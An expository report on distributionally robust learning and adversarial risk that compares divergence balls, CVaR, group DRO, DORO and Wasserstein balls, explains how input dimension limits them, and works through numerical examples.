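# Distributionally robust and adversarial-risk learning: what it protects against and how dimension limits it

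## Average loss, worst-case loss and the kinds of change between training and use

Distributionally robust learning is a family of methods for training predictive models to keep working when the data they are used on differ from the data they learned from. Ordinary training minimizes a model's average error on a collection of examples, while robust training minimizes its error under the worst of a stated set of changes to those examples. The idea comes from statistics, operations research and control theory, whose terminology still conflicts.

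### Loss, risk and shift

A supervised learning problem consists of pairs of an input x (a photograph, a patient's measurements) and a label y (the animal in the photograph, the diagnosis). A model with parameters θ predicts the label from the input, and a loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) scores the prediction. The loss might be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, or the squared difference between a predicted number and the true one. Log loss, which is common in this subject, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true label, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. The risk of a model is its expected loss over the distribution that generates the pairs.

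Nobody has that distribution. A practitioner has n examples, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the θ that makes their average loss smallest:

(1/n) · [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)]

Minimising average loss on the training examples makes sense if they come from the distribution on which people will later use the model. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called that condition an "extremely brittle implicit contract" that is difficult to check and rarely holds in practice. They had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very badly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident in their wrong transcriptions.

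The distribution a model is trained on (the source) can differ from the distribution it is used on (the target) in several ways. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For example, a hospital might train a diagnostic model mostly on young patients and then use it mostly on old ones, while the same symptoms at any given age still point to the same disease. Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same, as when flu becomes three times as common but its symptoms don't change. The labelling rule itself can also change, which many authors call concept shift. For example, when a health authority lowers the threshold for high blood pressure, some readings that used to be labelled healthy are now labelled high.

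Most methods that use density ratios assume covariate shift. *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) lists natural cases of it: surveys whose response rates vary with the respondent's characteristics, medical results from an unrepresentative population, and datasets in which an algorithm chose which examples to have labelled. But Amodei and colleagues object that the assumption is very strong and untestable, since a test would need the missing target labels, so a model that relies on it can fail silently. Label shift is easier to check because it implies that the target inputs are a mixture, in new proportions, of the inputs seen with each label in the source, and unlabelled target data can contradict that.

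### The worst case over an uncertainty set

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the single training distribution with a set of distributions and solves

minimise over θ the maximum over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Here θ is still the model, and U is the uncertainty set, also called the ambiguity set, which contains every distribution the designer wants protection against. Q is one distribution in U, and E_Q is the expected loss when the pairs come from Q. The inner maximisation finds the distribution in U that gives a model its highest expected loss, and the outer minimisation picks the model for which that loss is lowest. The maximisation can be pictured as an adversary's move, though most applications involve no hostile person.

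If U contains only the empirical distribution of the training data, the problem is ERM again. If U contains every distribution on some set of outcomes, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst outcome, and the problem becomes classical robust optimisation. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes this approach as potentially too conservative for practical use. The useful sets lie between these extremes. Early work used moment sets, which contain all distributions with, say, a given mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same moments, so a moment set always includes implausible distributions that ample data would rule out.

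Most later methods use a ball of distributions around the observed data, with a radius the designer chooses. A divergence ball contains the reweightings of the data whose f-divergence from it is below a limit. An f-divergence averages a convex function of the ratio between new and old probabilities, so it grows as the weights become more uneven. A Wasserstein ball contains the distributions that can be reached by moving probability mass a limited average distance. The designer can also restrict the adversary to changing one aspect of the data. For example, *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2020) guards against all label proportions within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence (an f-divergence) of those in the training data.

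The guarantee covers only members of U. For example, a model trained against every modest change in the proportions of cats and dogs has no guarantee on data that includes foxes.

The minimax idea is older than machine learning. Wald's paper *Statistical Decision Functions* proved, under rather weak conditions, that minimax solutions exist, using theorems about two-person games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A minimax solution is a decision rule that makes the largest expected loss as small as possible. Wald's 1950 book of the same title described the connection with games at length, according to the MacTutor history of mathematics archive. In 1958 Herbert Scarf applied similar reasoning to a vendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf's rule orders the mean, plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation that depends on prices and costs.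 This is the best order against the worst demand distribution with that mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues say that Scarf is commonly credited with pioneering DRO.

Peter Huber's 1964 work addressed a different problem, bad data, and Huber coined the term "distributional robustness" in 1981. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, connected the game to the maximum entropy principle from statistical physics. When only a few averages of a distribution are known, this principle recommends the most spread-out distribution with those averages. That distribution is also the best play in a game of log loss against an adversary who must respect the same averages. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2017) recounts that this game and ERM are two forms of one optimisation problem when source and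 target are the same. They are no longer equivalent once the distributions differ, and much of the covariate-shift work starts from that case.

### Four adversaries

It helps to ask of any robust method what its adversary may touch.

In Huber's contamination model, an adversary corrupts part of the training data. The observations come from the mixture (1 − ε)·P + ε·H, where P is the true distribution, ε is a small known fraction and H is any distribution. A stronger adversary inspects the sample after it is drawn and replaces up to a fraction ε of it with points of its choice.

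In divergence-ball DRO, the adversary can change the weights of the training examples, within a limit, but cannot add or alter examples. It can make rare examples common, so this method is useful when a subpopulation that is small in the training data may be large in use.

A third adversary moves the inputs. It may shift the pixels of an image slightly, leaving the label alone, and the usual limit is a distance for each input or, in a Wasserstein ball, a total for all of them. (Some Wasserstein sets permit changes to the labels as well.)

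The last adversary leaves the target inputs fixed and chooses the probability of each label at each input, subject to feature constraints. These require the expected values of certain functions of input and label to match the values measured on the source data. Liu and Ziebart's robust bias-aware (RBA) classifier minimizes expected log loss against this adversary. They contrast it with earlier minimax methods that treat the target distribution as unknown. RBA takes the target inputs as given, which is reasonable where unlabelled data are plentiful, and assumes the worst case only for the labels.

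Unlike the other adversaries, Huber's acts before the statistician does. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) bases its comparison of the two fields on this order. If the data are already corrupted, the statistician can examine them and try to undo the damage. This leads to an optimistic problem, in which the statistician minimises the loss over both the model and plausible cleaned-up versions of the data. In DRO the change comes after the model is fixed, so the statistician minimises the maximum loss over the possible changes. The two fields therefore treat extreme points in opposite ways.

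For an error t, Huber's robust loss is t²/2 when |t| is below a threshold k, and k|t| − k²/2 otherwise. With k = 1, an error of 10 gives a loss of 9.5, compared with 50 under t²/2. More importantly, the slope of the loss never exceeds k in magnitude, which limits how much a single outlier can affect the estimate.

The centre of the five measurements 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 can be estimated in several ways. Squared loss gives the mean, 2, and Huber's loss with k = 1 gives 0.25. DRO with squared loss gives 4 if an adversary may raise the weight of any measurement from one fifth to at most two fifths, because the adversary puts the full two fifths on the 10, where the loss is greatest. If the 10 is a recording error, Huber's estimate is the good one and DRO's is worse than the mean. The reverse is true if the 10 represents a kind of case that will be more common next year. We cannot tell from the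 data alone which situation we are in. "Robust loss" in the statistical literature nearly always means a loss of Huber's kind, and a reader who carries that meaning over to DRO will wrongly expect it to reduce the influence of outliers.

### Two meanings of "adversarial risk"

In the security literature, adversarial risk is the expected loss when each input may move, within a fixed distance, to wherever the loss is greatest:

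E[ maximum over x′ within distance ε of x of ℓ(θ; x′, y) ]

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) proposed adversarial risk as an objective for models that must withstand worst-case inputs. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that there is no universally agreed definition of the term, and gives conditions under which several definitions coincide. One of these is a distributionally robust optimization (DRO) problem over an ∞-Wasserstein ball, which limits how far any piece of probability mass can move. An ordinary Wasserstein ball limits only the total transport cost, so an adversary can still move a few points a long way.

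Some of the covariate-shift literature uses almost the same term for a game in which the adversary chooses labels and leaves the inputs unchanged. Ziebart's slides *Pessimism is Great for Machine Learning!* (2017) contrast "Empirical Risk Minimization" (ERM) with "Adversarial Risk Minimization". In his account, ERM minimises an approximate loss on the exact training data, because the loss one cares about, such as the number of mistakes, is usually too hard to minimise directly. The adversarial version keeps the exact loss but approximates the data, with an adversary choosing labels that fit the measured statistics. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift*, also describe their method as adversarial risk minimisation, and their adversary also perturbs labels. *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored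 Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses "covariate-level adversarial risk" to refer to an adversary who shifts probability between inputs.

A search for "adversarial risk" will therefore return papers that share little beyond a minimax formula, and showing that a method defends against one of these adversaries is not evidence that it defends against another. From here on, this report uses the term only in its security sense.

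### The density ratio

Under covariate shift, importance weighting can correct the training loss without an adversary if we know how the input distribution has changed. It multiplies the loss of each training example by the density ratio w(x), which is the target density at x divided by the source density at x. The average over source data then estimates the loss on the target.

Suppose the hospital's only relevant input is the patient's age group:

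| Age group | Share of source | Share of target | w(x) | Model's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 40 to 64 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 65 and over | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.6 |

The model's plain average loss on the source is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.19. Its loss on the target is 0.39, about twice as much. We can calculate the target loss without target labels by multiplying each source term by its weight, which gives 0.01 + 0.08 + 0.30 = 0.39.

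In the table, the ten oldest of the 100 training patients carry half of the total weight. When the ratios are larger than this, the estimate can vary widely from one sample to the next. Importance weighting also needs overlap, which means the source must put some probability wherever the target does. If the hospital had never seen a patient over 64, no weighting of the other patients could make up for the missing data.

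Real inputs do not fall into three cells, so practitioners have to estimate w(x), either by modelling the two densities or by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the ratio is either bounded above or known exactly. The RBA classifier uses the inverse, 1/w(x), to set how confident its predictions are. In the table, its predictions would be least confident for the oldest patients.

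Divergence-ball DRO also reweights the training data. Importance weighting uses one known set of weights, whereas DRO treats the weights as unknown and minimizes the loss under the worst set within the divergence limit.

### Three meanings of dimension

Wang and colleagues say that many earlier methods like theirs estimated the density ratio in low-dimensional spaces with kernel density estimators, which place a small bump of probability on each data point and add the bumps up. Dimension here means the number of input coordinates, which is nine for a table with nine columns and 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

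Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which the data vary, and it can be far smaller than the number of coordinates. Photographs from a camera circling a statue at a fixed height and distance have as many coordinates as any other photographs, but one number, the camera's angle, determines each picture. A method that usually performs worse with many coordinates may not do so here if it can find this structure.

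The method's designer chooses the number of feature constraints. Liu and Ziebart's examples with two coordinates and two classes use three constraints for the simplest averages, or six when squares and products are added. Extending the second set to 100 coordinates gives 5,151 constraints. If a neural network supplies the features instead, the number of constraints depends on the number of learned features and classes, not on the number of pixels in the image. With 2,000 learned features and ten classes, matching every feature for every class takes 20,000 equations.

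More constraints leave the label-choosing adversary less freedom, and in Liu and Ziebart's examples the larger set of constraints made the RBA classifier more certain where the target data lie. More input coordinates tend to make it less certain. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (Liu and Ziebart, 2017) reports that when the input space is large, the classifier's predictions can become almost uniform wherever source data are lacking, which is safe but gives the user almost no information.

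## What is proved about reweighted and displaced data

An adversary who can only reweight the training examples needs only their losses. A photograph with 150,528 coordinates and a patient record with nine each contribute a single loss, so the search for the worst weights is the same for both. This makes reweighting objectives easy to apply to images and text, though it doesn't guarantee that they work well there. An adversary who moves the inputs has to search over the coordinates themselves, which is harder, and exact formulas for the result exist only for fairly simple models.

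### Reweighting within a divergence ball

Let a model have losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ on the n training examples, and let the adversary multiply each loss ℓᵢ by a weight rᵢ. The weights cannot be negative, and they must average 1 so that the reweighted data still form a probability distribution. A divergence ball of radius ρ adds the condition

(1/n) · [f(r₁) + … + f(rₙ)] ≤ ρ

where f is the convex function that defines the divergence. It is zero at r = 1, so leaving the data alone costs nothing.

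The chi-squared divergence uses f(r) = (r − 1)², and here the worst case has a simple formula. Write each weight as 1 + dᵢ. The dᵢ average zero and their squares average at most ρ. The reweighted loss is the mean loss plus the average of dᵢ × (ℓᵢ − mean loss). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average cannot exceed √ρ times the standard deviation of the losses. The adversary reaches this bound by choosing each dᵢ in proportion to how far ℓᵢ lies above or below the mean. The worst-case loss is therefore

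mean loss + √(ρ × variance of the losses)

as long as no weight comes out negative. The example with the lowest loss is the one to watch, since its weight falls furthest. When the formula would need a negative weight it overstates the worst case, so it is still a safe upper bound, as Kuhn and colleagues prove in general.

Suppose an image classifier has a loss of 0.1 on daytime photographs, which make up 90% of its data, and 0.5 on night photographs, which make up the other 10%. The mean loss is 0.14, the variance is 0.9 × 0.04² + 0.1 × 0.36² = 0.0144, and the standard deviation is 0.12. At radius 0.25, the worst-case loss is 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.20. The adversary reaches this loss by giving each night photograph a weight of 2.5 and each daytime photograph a weight of about 0.83, which raises the night share from 10% to 25%.

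The formula is exact in this example up to radius 9, where the day photographs reach weight zero and the loss is 0.5. At radius 16 it would give 0.62, which is impossible because no photograph has a loss above 0.5. *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (2018) proves an exact equality for maximising rewards under a similar condition, that the sample variance is large enough compared with the gap between the highest reward and the average.

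Adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean loss can penalise a model for improving, so it does not always have the same effect as using the worst-case loss. Suppose the daytime loss falls from 0.1 to 0 while the night-time loss stays at 0.5. With a multiplier of 4, the mean plus the penalty rises from 0.62 to 0.65, even though the loss has not risen on any photograph. The true worst-case loss cannot rise in this situation, because its weights are never negative.

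There is a computational difference too. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) points out that the variance-penalised objective is in general non-convex even when the loss is convex, so a search may get stuck at a poor solution. The worst case over a ball is a maximum of convex functions and is therefore convex itself. (That paper puts a factor of ½ in its divergence, so a radius of 0.125 there is 0.25 here.)

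Other smooth divergences give a similar formula, but it is approximate and holds only for small balls. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra term is √(2ρ × variance). Raising the night share to 25% requires a Kullback–Leibler radius of about 0.092, where the approximation gives 0.192 instead of the exact 0.20.

An exact answer is available from duality, which replaces the search over n weights with a search over one or two numbers. For Kullback–Leibler it is

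worst-case loss = minimum over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ · log [average of exp(ℓᵢ/λ)] }

and the worst weights are proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/λ). A small λ concentrates them on the highest losses, and a large λ leaves them nearly equal.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the extra term to measure how fragile a model is. The term gives the rate at which expected loss rises as the ball grows from radius zero. For smooth divergences, that rate is the standard deviation of the losses. For total variation, which limits how much probability the adversary may shift, it is the gap between the largest and smallest loss. In the example, shifting 15% of the probability from day to night adds 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06, the same as before. A single extreme loss among a million can determine that gap, but it usually barely changes the standard deviation. Gotoh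 and colleagues suggest choosing the uncertainty set according to the kind of sensitivity one wants to control.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) comes from limiting the adversary more crudely, by capping every weight at 1/α, where α is between 0 and 1. The adversary does best by giving this maximum weight to the fraction α of the data with the highest losses, which uses up the total weight, and zero to the rest. CVaR is therefore the average loss over that worst fraction.

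It also has a form without any weights:

CVaR = minimum over η of { η + (1/α) · average of max(ℓᵢ − η, 0) }

This holds because the weights average 1, so for any number η the reweighted loss is η plus the reweighted average of ℓᵢ − η. Dropping the negative terms and raising the remaining weights to their maximum, 1/α, cannot decrease the total, so the result is an upper bound. The bound is exact when η is the loss that separates the worst fraction α from the rest.

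With α = 0.4, the worst 40% of the photographs are all the night ones and a third of the day ones. Their average loss is (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.20, as in the chi-squared ball, and the night photographs again have weight 2.5. The two results agree because the loss takes only two values. With many values, the chi-squared adversary increases the weights gradually with the loss, whereas CVaR gives zero weight to everything outside the worst fraction.

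The cap helps with large datasets, where training uses small random batches and the worst weights within a batch are not the worst weights in the whole dataset. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that for CVaR the variance of the gradient estimate falls in proportion to the batch size. The proof uses the fact that the chi-squared divergence of CVaR's weights is at most 1/α. The result does not hold for a chi-squared ball with a hard radius, because for any batch size the paper constructs a case in which the variance stays above a level that depends on the radius.

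### Only what the sample contains

*Fast Distributionally Robust Learning with Variance Reduced Min-Max Optimization* (2021) notes that f-divergences of this kind only compare distributions on the same points, so the adversary cannot add examples. A ball around the photographs above therefore contains no distribution with infrared pictures, however large the radius.

Within that limit, the protection is broad, and nobody has to name the subgroups beforehand. In a chi-squared ball of radius ρ, a subgroup's share of the data can grow from p to p + √(ρ·p·(1 − p)), capped at 1. At ρ = 0.25, a subgroup at 10% can reach 25%, and one at 1% can reach about 6%. CVaR bounds the average loss on every subgroup that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. Blanchet and colleagues credit Duchi and Namkoong with the argument that this can protect minorities whom a model serves badly, because their high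 losses lead the adversary to give them more weight.

These statements are about training losses. If the sample contains only three night photographs and the model has memorised them, their losses are low, so the adversary does not give them extra weight, and the robust loss does not reflect how the model would perform on a fourth. The radius of the ball depends on what the designer wants to protect against. Some authors shrink it as data accumulate because they are concerned only with sampling error, while others hold it fixed because they expect the distribution itself to change.

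### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, showed that in classification a divergence ball may change nothing. (They call the worst-case loss over the ball "adversarial risk", which adds a third meaning to the two already in circulation.)

Their argument is easiest to follow with 0–1 loss, which counts mistakes. The loss takes only two values, so the adversary can only put more weight on the mistakes. A model with error rate p then has a worst-case error of p + √(ρ·p·(1 − p)) in a chi-squared ball, up to a maximum of 1. The worst-case error rises with p until it reaches 1, so the robust objective ranks models in the same order as the ordinary error rate, except that it doesn't distinguish between models whose worst-case error is 1. Hu and colleagues prove the same for f-divergences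 in general.

Consider two diagnostic models for a health service whose city hospital sees 90% of the patients and whose rural clinic sees 10%. The radius is 0.25.

| | Error in the city | Error in the country | Average error | Worst case, any reweighting | Worst case, only the two shares change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

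Model B is nearly useless in the country, but it makes fewer mistakes overall, so both ERM and the divergence ball prefer it. The adversary in the fifth column can put more weight on model A's mistakes wherever they occur, as if a future population might consist largely of patients whom model A gets wrong. A real change in the patients is unlikely to produce such a population.

Hu and colleagues also have results for the smoother losses normally used in training, such as log loss. If the model can represent any function and data are unlimited, some robust solution makes the same predictions as the best possible classifier for the source distribution. For binary classifiers with finite data and a limited model, any point where robust training settles is also a point where ERM would settle with a steeper loss, one that penalises large errors more heavily relative to small ones.

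Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, summarise this as a collapse to ERM under classification losses, which is a little stronger than what Hu and colleagues proved. A linear classifier trained with a steeper log loss can have a different boundary from one trained with ordinary log loss, but the theorems rule out any general reason to expect the new boundary to make fewer mistakes after a shift. The steeper-loss result also holds for regression, but it is less discouraging there because regression often uses the same loss in training and in use. The steeper loss may therefore make the model more robust to the shifts it was built for.

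As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose tying the weights together. The user sorts the training examples into groups by class, disease subtype, or time and place of collection. The adversary may change the proportions of the groups but must treat all members of a group alike. For small chi-squared radii, the worst case is the average loss plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the group losses. The last column of the table shows this case, where model A has no penalty because its two groups have equal losses. If the adversary may choose any proportions, the method becomes group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group.

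Hu and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets, using linear classifiers and a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.5, and measured the worst error that a change in class proportions could cause. On a letter-recognition dataset, this error was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for the unstructured ball and 22.5% for the structured one. The structured method had a higher ordinary error than ERM on that dataset, at 19.3% against 14.3%. The unstructured ball had a higher ordinary error than ERM on all eight datasets and a higher worst-case error on five. The test applied the same kind of shift that the structured method trains against, so it confirms that the optimisation works but doesn't measure performance under shifts that don't follow the group boundaries.

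### Mislabelled examples

A high loss can mean a hard case or a wrong label, and the reweighting adversary treats the two alike. If half of the night photographs in the example have wrong labels, the mislabeled photographs make up 5% of the data but carry 12.5% of the weight at radius 0.25. Training then fits the wrong labels more closely. Hu and colleagues suspect that this is why the unstructured ball did badly in their experiments. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) describes sensitivity to outliers as a critical barrier to wider use of DRO.

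One response is to minimise over the weights in the ball instead of maximising, as *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) does, so that examples with large losses lose weight during training. This suits data in which a large loss usually means a bad label, but it gives up the original protection. In the photograph example, removing all the night scenes produces a chi-squared divergence of only 0.11, so minimising over a ball of radius 0.25 can discard them all and give a reported loss of 0.1.

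A compromise is to discard a little of the data and apply a robust loss to the rest. *Statistical Learning under Adversarial Distribution Shift* (Dan, 2021) presents one such method, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation). It assumes that at most a fraction ε of the data is bad, removes the fraction whose removal makes the robust loss smallest, and applies a divergence ball or CVaR to what remains. With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.4, DORO would discard half of the night photographs, and the robust loss would fall from 0.20 to about 0.15. This is the right result if the discarded photographs were mislabelled, but if their labels were correct, it removes half the evidence about the group that most needed protection.

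Li and colleagues object that the algorithm DORO uses in practice has no proven error bound, and that DORO's theory does not reduce to the standard guarantees of robust statistics when the shift is set to zero. They argue that contamination before training and shift after it need separate treatment, because an uncertainty set meant to cover both tends to guard against outliers in the future test data instead of the training data.

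Hanselle and colleagues treat the choice between optimism and pessimism as a setting in the training procedure. A user can be optimistic about labels and pessimistic about group proportions in the same objective. In their image and reward-modelling experiments, suitably chosen combinations often beat the best single method, but which combination won depended on the task, the measure of success and the data available for tuning. The user therefore needs a validation set that resembles future data, which is hard to get.

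### Moving the data: Wasserstein balls

A Wasserstein ball contains distributions that no reweighting of the training data can produce. Let z be an input together with its label, and let p be at least 1. If moving one unit of probability from z to z′ counts as ‖z − z′‖ᵖ, the ball of radius ε contains every distribution that the adversary can reach from the training data with a total of at most εᵖ. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) gives the rate at which the training data approach the true distribution in Wasserstein distance, which is slow when z has many coordinates.

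Searching through all these distributions looks hopeless, but duality reduces it to one number and a separate search for each training point:

worst-case loss = minimum over λ ≥ 0 of { λεᵖ + average over i of [ maximum over z of ℓ(θ; z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖ᵖ ] }

Here λ sets the penalty for moving a training point, and each point zᵢ moves to wherever the loss minus that penalty is greatest.

It is easy to check that, for any λ, the right-hand side is an upper bound on the expected loss of every distribution in the ball. Wherever a piece of probability ends up, its loss equals the loss net of travel plus the travel cost. The net loss cannot exceed the maximum in the formula, and the travel costs cannot average more than εᵖ. Proving that the best λ makes the two sides equal is harder and requires some technical conditions.

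When p = 1 there is an even simpler bound. Suppose the loss never changes by more than L per unit of distance, so that L is its Lipschitz constant. At a price of λ = L no journey is worth making, and the worst-case loss is at most

mean loss + L × ε

Kuhn and colleagues show in their 2024 survey that this is an equality if the loss is convex in the data and the data may lie anywhere in space. They also warn that computing L is NP-hard for general losses, so the formula is mainly useful for models whose slope we can write down.

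Logistic regression is one of these. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−y·(w·x))), where y is +1 or −1 and w holds the model's weights. The logistic curve is never steeper than 1, so the loss changes by at most the size of w for each unit that x moves. If the adversary may move inputs but may not change labels, the worst-case loss equals

average log loss + ε‖w‖

The norm of w must be the dual of the norm that measures movement. With w = (3, 4) and Euclidean distance, ‖w‖ is 5, so a radius of 0.1 adds 0.5. If distance is the largest change in any one coordinate, the dual norm is the sum of absolute weights, 7, so the same radius adds 0.7.

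Fitting a logistic regression with a penalty on the norm of its weights solves a Wasserstein DRO problem. The theory explains why the penalty helps and which norm suits each kind of movement of the data, but it does not produce a new classifier.

The equality also requires that the score be linear in the inputs, the labels stay fixed, p be 1, and the inputs be free to take any value. The last condition matters because the adversary reaches the bound by moving a tiny fraction of the data an enormous distance. Moving one patient in a thousand by 100 units gives an average displacement of 0.1, and with ‖w‖ = 5 it raises the average loss by close to 0.5. The resulting record may have a blood pressure of minus 3,000. If inputs have natural limits, as pixels do, the penalty still gives an upper bound, but the real worst case may be much milder.

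Squared loss behaves differently. It grows faster than distance, so with p = 1 the adversary can make the expected loss infinite at any radius above zero. With p = 2 the worst case is finite again. Blanchet and colleagues give the formula for linear regression with fixed labels:

worst-case squared loss = (√(mean squared error) + ε‖w‖)²

If the mean squared error is 4, ‖w‖ is 5 and ε is 0.1, the worst case is (2 + 0.5)² = 6.25. When ‖w‖ is the sum of absolute weights, minimising the worst case is the same as fitting the square-root LASSO, an established method for regression with many variables.

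The norm penalty also makes possible the 2025 result of Li and colleagues. They consider linear models with convex losses of limited slope, including logistic regression, when an adversary has replaced a fraction ε of the training examples (ε here is contamination, not distance). The penalty accounts for later shifts, and bad data cannot distort it because it involves only w. Their algorithm therefore only has to minimise an average loss over contaminated examples, and at each step it estimates the average it needs with a method from robust statistics that tolerates outliers. The error in the final objective is proportional to √ε and to the size of the best w. The number of examples required grows roughly as the number of coordinates divided by ε. The result covers much less than DORO was designed for, since it applies to linear models and to movement of the inputs, not to changes in the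 proportions of subgroups.

Li and colleagues also examined an earlier proposal that enlarges the Wasserstein ball so that a fraction ε of the probability may differ without limit. As the transport radius shrinks to zero, that objective becomes a variant of CVaR and concentrates on the examples with the largest losses, the opposite of what someone with dirty data wants.

### Adversarial risk as a transport problem

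Adversarial risk is the case p = ∞, in which the adversary can move each point by at most ε. An ordinary Wasserstein ball, with finite p, limits only an average over all points, so the adversary can move some points farther by moving others less.

Limiting the average displacement instead of each point's displacement can make the worst-case error much larger. Suppose a classifier gets 100 points right, 10 of them at distance 0.5 from its decision boundary and 90 at distance 2. If each point may move at most 0.2, none can cross the boundary and the adversarial error is zero. If the points may move 0.2 on average, the adversary can move them a total of 20 units. Moving the 10 near points to the boundary takes 5 units, and the remaining 15 are enough to move 7.5 of the far points there, since a point's probability mass can be split. The worst-case error is therefore 17.5%.

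If each point moves by at most ε, the average move is also at most ε. A bound on the loss over a Wasserstein ball of radius ε therefore bounds adversarial risk at distance ε, but the example shows that the reverse is false.

For small radii and smooth losses, the extra loss is about ε times a summary of how steeply the loss rises around each training point, and the choice of p determines the summary. With p = 2, it is the root mean square slope, by a formula in Kuhn and colleagues' survey. As p grows, it approaches the average slope, which is the value for adversarial risk. With p = 1, the bound uses the steepest slope anywhere. In least squares, the slope at a point is 2‖w‖ times the size of its residual, the gap between prediction and truth. The small-radius penalty that Hanselle and colleagues derive for their version of Wasserstein DRO contains the average absolute residual, so it matches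 the adversarial-risk case, which has a fixed limit for every point.

### A price on distance instead of a limit

For a neural network the inner maximum in these formulas has no closed form, and hill-climbing on the loss may stop at a local peak. Blanchet and colleagues credit Sinha and colleagues (2018) with making the connection between optimal transport and adversarial training explicit. The approach of Sinha and colleagues was to take the dual formula with p = 2, fix the price λ in advance, and train the model to minimise

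average over i of [ maximum over z of ℓ(θ; z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖² ]

When the loss is smooth, a large enough fixed penalty on moving the data removes the problem of local peaks. Suppose the slope of the loss changes by at most M per unit of distance, and the penalty is λ times the squared distance moved. If λ is above M/2, subtracting the penalty adds more downward curvature than the loss can offset, so the loss minus the penalty has a single peak, which gradient ascent will find.

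A point now moves farther where the loss is steeper. If λ = 2.5 and the loss is roughly linear near two training points, with slopes 1 and 2, the points move by 0.2 and 0.4, and their losses rise by 0.2 and 0.8. Under a fixed limit, both points would have moved the same distance.

The duality argument also gives a certificate. After training, we can measure the average squared distance the points moved, which is (0.04 + 0.16)/2 = 0.1 in this example. The penalised average plus λ times 0.1 is exactly the worst-case loss over all distributions within a budget of 0.1. For any other budget, replacing 0.1 with that budget gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

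However, a λ large enough to guarantee a single peak may allow only very small movements. The argument also fails for networks built from ReLU units, the common kind whose output is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. Their slope jumps at the threshold, so M is infinite and no λ is large enough. Standard adversarial training keeps the fixed limit, but its search may miss the worst point, so it has no certificate of this kind.

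### Choosing between the two kinds of ball

Neither a transport ball nor a divergence ball can replace the other. To raise the share of night photographs from 10% to 25% by transport, the adversary has to change 15% of all the photographs from day to night. If a typical day photograph lies 10 units from the nearest night photograph, the average distance moved is 1.5. But a ball of radius 1.5 also allows every photograph to move by 1.5 units, which might be enough to turn a cat into a dog. A model that has to handle such changes will probably be too cautious to use. Conversely, no divergence ball of this kind contains the training photographs with a single pixel altered. Blanchet and colleagues describe a construction from 2023 that treats each example's weight as an extra coordinate, which lets the adversary both reweight and move the data under a single limit.

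The usefulness of a Wasserstein guarantee also depends on the distance it uses. Shifting a detailed photograph a few pixels sideways can change it greatly in pixel distance, though a person would hardly notice. The table shows what each objective covers, with importance weighting and the RBA classifier included for comparison.

| Objective | Change it covers | Change it misses | What the user must supply |
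|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | Any change in the distribution | Labelled examples |
| Importance weighting | One known change in the inputs | A new labelling rule; inputs that the source never produces | The density ratio |
| Divergence ball | Any reweighting of the examples within the limit, including unnamed subgroups | New inputs; for classification error, often no gain over ERM | A divergence and a radius |
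| CVaR | Growth of any subgroup with at least a share α of the data | New inputs; smaller subgroups that come to dominate | The fraction α |
| Structured ball or group DRO | New proportions of named groups | Changes inside a group; groups that nobody named | A group for every example; a radius, except in group DRO |
| DORO | Reweighting, with up to a fraction ε of bad examples | Rare but genuine cases that it discards as bad | ε, and a radius or α |
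| Wasserstein ball | Movement of the data by a limited average distance, including to new inputs | Large changes in the shares of groups that lie far apart; new labels, if the cost forbids them | A distance, an exponent p and a radius |
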